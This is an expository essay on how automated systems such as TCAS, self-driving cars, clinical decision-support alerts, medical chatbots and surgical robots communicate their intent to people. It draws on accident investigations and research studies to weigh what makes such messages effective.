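Collision-avoidance systems leave less room for misunderstanding. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) uses a few spoken commands, and pilots train to respond to each one in a set way. As the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes it, the system works in four steps above 20,000 feet:

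1. Each aircraft's computer sends radio signals to others nearby. From their replies, it calculates the time left until their closest approach. Two aircraft seven nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 35 seconds.
2. At 48 seconds, the system announces "Traffic, traffic". The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
3. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft will pass too close, the two computers coordinate. One crew hears "Climb, climb" and the other "Descend, descend". Each should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without asking air traffic control.
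4. The computers keep checking, and can call for a faster climb or descent or reverse the original command.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS. A single controller in Zurich was handling them while also guiding a third aircraft from another workstation. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and his main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

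The table gives the final sequence from the FAA's clock times.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announced traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both went down |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew read it back |
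| 22 | TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was to their right, but it was to their left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS command |
| 8 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both instructions were clear, but they were incompatible, and the crew followed the human controller.

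By Clark and Brennan's standard, the crew and the controller had grounded their plan well, since the controller gave an instruction and the crew repeated it. But the controller didn't know that the two TCAS computers had coordinated a different plan. TCAS didn't transmit its commands to him, and he didn't take in the Boeing crew's radio report, partly because another aircraft was calling him on his second workstation.

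The word "climb" also left out the most important fact, that the other aircraft was probably being told to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), noted that the Tupolev's crew didn't take this into account. There is no time for TCAS to explain this during an emergency, so pilots have to learn it beforehand.

The crews' training had not settled whether to follow the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. Under the Boeing operator's manual, pilots were to follow TCAS. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority. Each crew did roughly what its airline had taught, and the FAA concludes that there would have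 been no collision if both had followed TCAS.

A near miss in Japan in January 2001 had already revealed the problem. A controller confused two flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew descended despite a TCAS command to climb, while the other aircraft followed its own TCAS command to descend. The pilots could see each other and swerved in time, but nine people on the 747 were seriously injured. Japan made its recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

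In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a TCAS command even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so is too dangerous. From 27 November 2003, ICAO's strengthened procedures stressed that pilots should follow the command and never manoeuvre against it. The BFU also wanted TCAS to send its commands to controllers automatically, so that controllers wouldn't depend on a radio call.

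Pilots sometimes responded to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster instead of slower. Version 7.1 of TCAS, published in 2008, replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which makes the direction clear. It also allowed TCAS to reverse its commands in more situations, including some in which one crew does the opposite of what it was told.

### Asking a driver to take over

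Some cars can drive themselves under limited conditions and prompt the driver to resume control when those conditions end. Engineers call this prompt a take-over request. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds, so the length of the warning matters.

In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators. Drivers took a little under three seconds on average to respond. They were faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised a take-over, and slower when holding a phone or tablet. Sounds and vibrations produced faster responses than visual messages alone, as one would expect when drivers are looking elsewhere.

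The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because some take far longer. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control, their times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26. Some may have taken their time because there was no emergency, but a three-second warning would have left many of them unprepared.

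Drivers can also touch the wheel before they understand the traffic. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds. With the shorter warning, drivers decided faster but generally drove worse, for example by changing lanes without checking properly. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.

The international rule for automated lane keeping, United Nations Regulation 157, requires the car to make its request to take over more insistent within four seconds if the driver doesn't respond. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car stops itself, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. This timing suits a planned hand-over at the end of a motorway better than an obstacle 100 metres ahead, which the car has to deal with itself.

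### When no request comes

A car can request help only if it detects that it needs it. Many driver-assistance systems steer and control speed but leave the driver responsible throughout, so the driver has to know in advance what the system won't do.

Telling drivers about an automated car's limits may not be enough to prevent crashes. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car approached a stationary dummy car or a bag that it wasn't going to avoid. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

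Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved a similar expectation. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. On 24 February, one struck a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. According to the NTSB, a witness who had changed lanes to avoid the Honda said its lights were off. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit stopped cars on a motorway in Philadelphia, killing two people.

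The NTSB (2026) found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the system just before either crash, and concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both. Its probable cause for the Philadelphia crash includes the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, which a better explanation of BlueCruise's limits would not have prevented.

*Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports Ford's position that BlueCruise is not a crash-avoidance system and doesn't replace the driver's attention. KVIA quotes the company as saying investigators found "no quality defects or equipment failures". This doesn't contradict the NTSB's conclusion, because a system can work as its makers intended while its users expect it to do something else. Letting people take their hands off the wheel may encourage them to expect more than the manual describes.

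The NTSB recommended better monitoring of drivers' attention, federal performance standards, mandatory crash recording and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding, but it can't impose any of these. The United States doesn't require partial automation systems to store data about a crash, so investigators may be unable to establish what a car displayed and when.

### Driverless cars, police and road workers

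A car with nobody inside has to communicate its intent to people on the road. Research on pedestrian displays mostly covers whether the car will yield, but a police officer or road worker may need to stop it, redirect it or find out why it is moving.

In April 2022, San Francisco police stopped a driverless Cruise car whose headlights were off. As an officer walked away from it, the car drove across the junction and stopped again further on. It seemed to onlookers to be fleeing. Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to pull over. That may have been a sensible plan, but the officer had no way to learn of it before the car moved. A recorded sentence from a loudspeaker would have been enough to explain it.

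Communication from people to driverless cars can also fail. A road worker may wave traffic through a red light or hold it at a green one. Human drivers learn that the worker's signal takes priority, and a driverless car needs the same rule and the ability to recognise the signal. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars obstructed its crews or entered emergency scenes. The department reported these incidents itself and didn't give a rate per mile, so they don't show how driverless cars compare with human drivers.

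California responded with a 2024 law that requires companies to provide an emergency telephone line and a two-way voice link in each car, so that officials can reach a person. Companies must also keep their cars out of an area when emergency services tell them to. The requirements took effect in July 2026. They partly avoid the problem of designing cars that can explain their actions, because a remote employee can answer the officer's questions. This only works if the employee answers quickly and can tell what the car is about to do.

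### What aviation regulators expect from AI teammates

In 2022, the US National Academies published *Human-AI Teaming*, a report for the Air Force. Mica Endsley chaired the committee, and her theory of situation awareness underlies much of the work on transparency. The report distinguished transparency, which lets people understand in real time what a system is doing and will do, from explanations, which look back at why it acted. A pilot whose aircraft is slowing down needs to know immediately what the system is doing, but can learn why later. The report was largely a research agenda, written before general-purpose chat assistants became common.

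The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) turned similar ideas into guidance for manufacturers in March 2024. It distinguishes cooperation, in which an AI system helps people reach their own goal under a fixed division of tasks, from collaboration, in which the people and the system share a goal and can redivide the tasks as they go. EASA considers communication essential only for collaboration. This seems too lenient, because Asiana's automatic throttle had a fixed job and still confused the crew.

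The guidance covers several of the decisions that proactive agents have to make:

- **Before an action:** the system should inform the crew if the action will affect the flight. For instance, it should announce that it is about to lower the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft performs.
- **In an emergency:** messages should be short, and explanations can wait until afterwards.
- **When a decision needs checking:** the system should ask a person to confirm it, early enough for them to intervene, and choose a channel that isn't already busy.
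- **When it finds a better plan:** the system should propose it with reasons, and act on a refusal.
- **When something fails:** the system should share its diagnosis, a way to resolve the problem and the likely consequences.

EASA also suggests that people who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations. Designing around that preference is risky, because pilots who trust the automation too much are the most likely to miss its mistakes.

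The guidance is not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover AI assistance and human–AI teaming, and a second proposal was to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance for comment. The draft adds advanced automation, in which the person may be supervising remotely or not present.

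In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It advised authorities to ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied would have met that standard in normal conditions but not in many abnormal ones.

### From fixed commands to free speech

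An agent built on a language model could help with some of these problems because, unlike a fixed display, it could answer questions that its designers didn't foresee. The crew whose aircraft didn't descend could have asked the agent why. If it had replied, "The cruising altitude is still set to 31,000 feet," they could have fixed the entry before losing 90 knots.

Free-form speech is less useful when time is short. At two and a half words per second, a 20-word explanation takes eight seconds, but pilots are expected to be climbing or descending within five seconds of a TCAS instruction. An agent in a cockpit or car would therefore still need a few fixed commands for emergencies, and a rule for what happens if its advice conflicts with them.

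Fixed wording is also easier to correct. Once the industry learned that pilots misunderstood "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", it could replace the phrase in every updated aircraft. An agent that writes new wording for each message may use a confusing phrase only once, so nobody collects enough cases to notice the problem. Developers would have to test whether people understand its messages in general, which is harder than testing a list of commands.

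Airline pilots are hard to compare with people who use AI agents. Pilots train with their equipment and still misunderstand it, so people who start using an agent without any training may well do worse. But in most office tasks people can stop and ask, and many mistakes are reversible. Accident reports don't show how often messages work, because investigators study the flights on which something went wrong and not the many on which a crew correctly followed an instruction to climb.

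Sarter and Woods's method would transfer to AI agents more easily than their numbers would. A researcher could interrupt someone working with an agent, ask what the agent will do next and under what conditions it would stop, and compare the answers with what it then does. The test should include a change the agent makes without a command and a failure that removes something from the screen. Otherwise, people who can predict only the routine steps may seem to understand the agent fully.

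## Does communicated intent prevent errors in medical care?

Hospitals have the longest record of software that interrupts people at work. A prescribing program that detects a possible drug interaction, for example, shows the doctor a warning before the order goes through. These programs usually recommend a step and leave the clinician to take it, so they communicate an assessment of the patient and a proposed action.

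The message then has to be correct, the clinician has to understand it and act on it, and the patient has to do better as a result. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in Nairobi in which a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She says an AI tool that double-checks her work helped her recognise a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect, so the message was correct, and Njeri acted on it. The child has started medication and may need surgery, so it is not yet known whether the child will do better. Most studies measure only one or two of these three conditions.

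### Warnings that doctors dismiss

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding warnings can become a habit, which leads clinicians to miss important ones too.

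An override rate doesn't show whether the clinician or the alert was wrong. As *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, the patient is a known exception, or there is a good clinical reason. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) reviewed a sample of overrides and judged 53% appropriate. The share ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for advice about patients' kidney function. A hospital that removed the alerts its doctors ignored could therefore lose some of the most useful ones.

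A narrowly targeted alert can do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. Of those overrides, 845 involved patients who had taken such a drug before. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for these patients, compared with 4% for everyone else. They may have known that the patient tolerated the drug or assumed that a familiar prescription was safe. The counts don't show which explanation applies or whether any patient avoided harm.

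Hospitals have also tried sending fewer alerts. The 2025 review describes a large academic medical centre whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and brought it back with stricter criteria and 75% fewer alerts. Doctors accepted the new version more readily, but this doesn't show that patients were safer.

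Deciding which alerts to remove is hard. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* reports that doctors disagree about which ones can safely be removed. It also describes a machine-learning program that predicted which alerts doctors would override, with 91% to 96% accuracy. Where doctors override 90% of alerts, a program that always predicted an override would be right 90% of the time, which makes that accuracy less impressive. A program trained on past overrides also learns to suppress the alerts that doctors were wrong to dismiss.

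Some alerts are correct but badly timed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that prompts doctors to verify the medicines a new patient takes at home. It appears if the doctor opens the form before the pharmacists have finished their part, when there is nothing yet to verify, so changing when it appears would help more than rewording it.

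### What two sepsis alerts told clinicians

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on admitted patients in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

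Even the model's correct alerts often came too late to be useful, because it took account of antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 87% of the time overall, but only 53% of the time when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Guessing would score 50%.

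The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. At one health system in 2023, staff acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis alerts they received.

A system from Johns Hopkins University, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), had a better reception. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, describe how it works:

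1. The model calculates the risk of sepsis but waits for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerts anyone. Clinicians had asked for this, because they wanted something they could check at the bedside.
2. The alert opens a page that lists the measurements the model used, with a star beside the most important.
3. The clinician confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information is available.
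4. The same page helps the team manage treatment.

Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and for 53% within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The 38% figure isn't an independent measure of whether the alerts were correct, because the clinicians had just read the alerts they were confirming.

The stars probably explain little of this. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses, none of whom fully understood the model. Some wrongly thought it compared measurements with fixed limits. They rarely had time to examine the starred factors and didn't think knowing the model's logic would change their decisions. They trusted it because colleagues recommended it, they had watched it work, and they could examine the patient themselves. They also appreciated that it didn't prompt them repeatedly, unlike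 the hospital's previous alert, which one doctor recalled "kept telling you to reorder lactate every time you'd open the patient's chart".

Patients with sepsis were less likely to die when a clinician confirmed their TREWS alert within three hours than when confirmation took longer. This comparison wasn't randomized, and a quick response may also be a sign of a well-staffed ward. TREWS and Epic's model also differed in their training data and in how much support hospitals gave them, so comparing the two can't show which part of the design mattered.

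Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It performed better than the original on every measure, but most of its alerts were still false. The proportion of false alerts depends on what a nurse takes an alert to mean. The figures below are for a threshold that detects 60% of the patients who develop sepsis.

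| What the alert is taken to mean | Alerts to check for each correct one |
|---|---|
| Sepsis at some point during this stay | 4 to 8 |
| Sepsis within 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| Sepsis within 4 hours | 24 to 69 |

A message such as "high risk of sepsis" leaves out the time frame. If a nurse takes it to mean sepsis within the next few hours, it will nearly always be wrong, but it is fairly useful for drawing up a list of patients to watch. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number, but Wong and colleagues found that it wouldn't make the remaining ones much more reliable. They measured whether the predictions were correct, not whether patients did better.

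The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a much simpler alert, tested at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from 2019 to 2021. It went off when a patient met at least two of three criteria: fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness. The trial covered 45 wards and about 60,000 adults. The software first recorded alerts on every ward without showing them, and then groups of wards switched the display on in random order. According to NEJM, the alert went to both the patient's nurse and doctor, who had been trained in how to respond and were expected to acknowledge it and document what they did.

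Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible. The trial tested the alert together with the training and the duty to respond, so it can't show how much the alert alone achieved. The result evidently didn't require a sophisticated prediction. Staff could check all three criteria in a minute, and they knew whose job it was to act.

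Other studies support the same conclusion with less certainty. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death but no clear difference in how many patients needed intensive care.

### A traffic light in Nairobi

Sepsis alerts look for one condition. Njeri's tool, AI Consult, checks whole visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback from a language model, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the history, tests, diagnosis or medicines, GPT-4o reviews everything entered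 so far and returns one of three colours:

- **Green:** no concerns. A tick appears.
- **Yellow:** moderate concerns. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a safety problem. A window opens, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can keep the original decision.

This is close to Horvitz's rule for interrupting, with a more intrusive signal for a more serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the adjustments this took. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment, and taking it back was awkward. An early design had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Early prompts also produced red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history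 that no one in a busy clinic would have filled.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. For the others, the software produced the same alerts but hid them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors who didn't know about the tool then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits.

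In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14, which implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The reviewers agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, and they saw only the written record. The tool also prompted clinicians to write longer notes, which may have made some visits look better than they were.

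The reviews also show how well the colours matched the quality of care.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Red was a useful warning of errors in diagnosis and treatment. But reviewers found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended on green, so a clinician who took the green tick as approval would have been wrong fairly often. The colours didn't help predict errors in the choice of tests.

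At first, clinicians largely ignored the red alerts. In February, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then recruited respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and told clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than the rest in February, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% fewer afterwards.

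Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because engineers also fixed a fault in February that had made the alerts slow to appear. But the same model was giving the advice, so something other than the quality of the advice had changed. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that could see the colours and hardly changed in the other group. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

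Patients didn't report feeling better as a result. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they hadn't improved, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 39% of patients answered. Their reports to Penda may also be a poor measure of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who hadn't (7.9% against 12.3%), apparently because some people are content with an antibiotic they don't need.

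In one case, an infant died despite correct alerts from AI Consult. The infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult issued several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. At that early stage, the alerts weren't reliably visible and Penda didn't record acknowledgements, so no one knows whether the clinician saw them.

### Better notes, same recovery

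OpenAI funded the 2025 study and took part in its analysis. A largely different team then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, for which OpenAI provided only technical support and computing credits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

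Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the tool may have had no effect. The trial had 9,691 patients, enough to detect a halving of failures. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so there is little room for any tool to improve outcomes.

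For the trial, expert doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of all the cases, including those where the advice was followed, so they must often have disapproved when clinicians followed good advice only partly.

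Most of the loss therefore occurred when a correct message did not lead to a complete response. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, unlike Penda during its coaching campaign. They also began enrolling patients in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult.

Experts who compared 2,000 records found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool, where the odds of an appropriate one were about 1.7 times as high. The title of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) is accurate about those decisions, but a reader could easily take it to mean that patients recovered faster. A model newer than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but 92% of the red alerts were already sound, so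 there was more to gain from getting clinicians to act on them.

### Chatbots that talk to patients

A clinician can check a red alert against their training and the patient in the room, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a headache lacks that training and often doesn't know which facts matter.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them.

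In the conversations, people left out important symptoms, and the models often answered without asking about them. When a model did mention the right condition, people didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models are from 2024. Because the participants were acting out a scenario, the study could measure correctness and understanding but not effects on anyone's health.

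A model designed to take a medical history is much better at asking questions. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had actors consult either Google's AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text, using 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. Doctors don't usually work by text chat, which may have held them back. The actors also knew their cases and answered whatever they were asked, whereas real patients forget things, misjudge what is relevant and sometimes stop replying.

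Handing over to a human is a separate skill. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a test with 2,069 real patients of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and gives the specialist a summary. Consultations took 3.1 minutes on average instead of 4.4, and both doctors and patients rated communication more highly. A shorter visit is a benefit only if the summary left out nothing important, which neither visit length nor ratings can show.

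A chatbot could address missing facts and uncertainty in the same message. For a headache, it could write, "I don't know whether this came on suddenly. If it did, call an ambulance now," rather than say it is fairly confident the headache is a migraine. If the chatbot passes the case to a nurse, it should note in the summary that the question is still unanswered, so that the nurse doesn't assume the answer was no.

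### Robots on the ward and in the operating theatre

Unlike alerts and chatbots, which can only recommend, a robot can cut or push. In *SRT-H* (2025), Kim and colleagues describe a surgical robot that uses two models. One uses camera images to choose the next step, which it outputs in words, and the other turns those words into movement. The robot completed all 17 steps of clipping and cutting the vessels and ducts on each of eight gallbladders removed from pigs. People could correct it by speaking.

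The robot chooses its next step in words, which it could show to a surgeon before it moves. The study measured whether the robot completed the operation, but did not test whether a surgeon who read the words could stop a mistake in time. The robot also operated on dead tissue, so the result can't show whether announcing its steps makes surgery safer for patients.

The evidence from working hospitals concerns simpler robots. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, studied a delivery robot that announced its arrival aloud. Staff on a maternity ward mostly liked it. Staff on wards with cancer patients, where the work was more stressful and interruptions were less welcome, resented the same announcements, and one nurse who was on the telephone threatened to kick the robot. The message was correct and everyone understood it, but the robot delivered it at the wrong moment and kept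 repeating it. The researchers studied the staff's reactions, not their patients' health.

A surgical robot that announced all 17 steps in the same tone could have a similar problem, because the surgeon might stop listening before the step that mattered. Using the same idea as Penda's colours, the robot could instead show routine movements on a screen, but say aloud when it is about to cut a duct and wait for the surgeon to agree.
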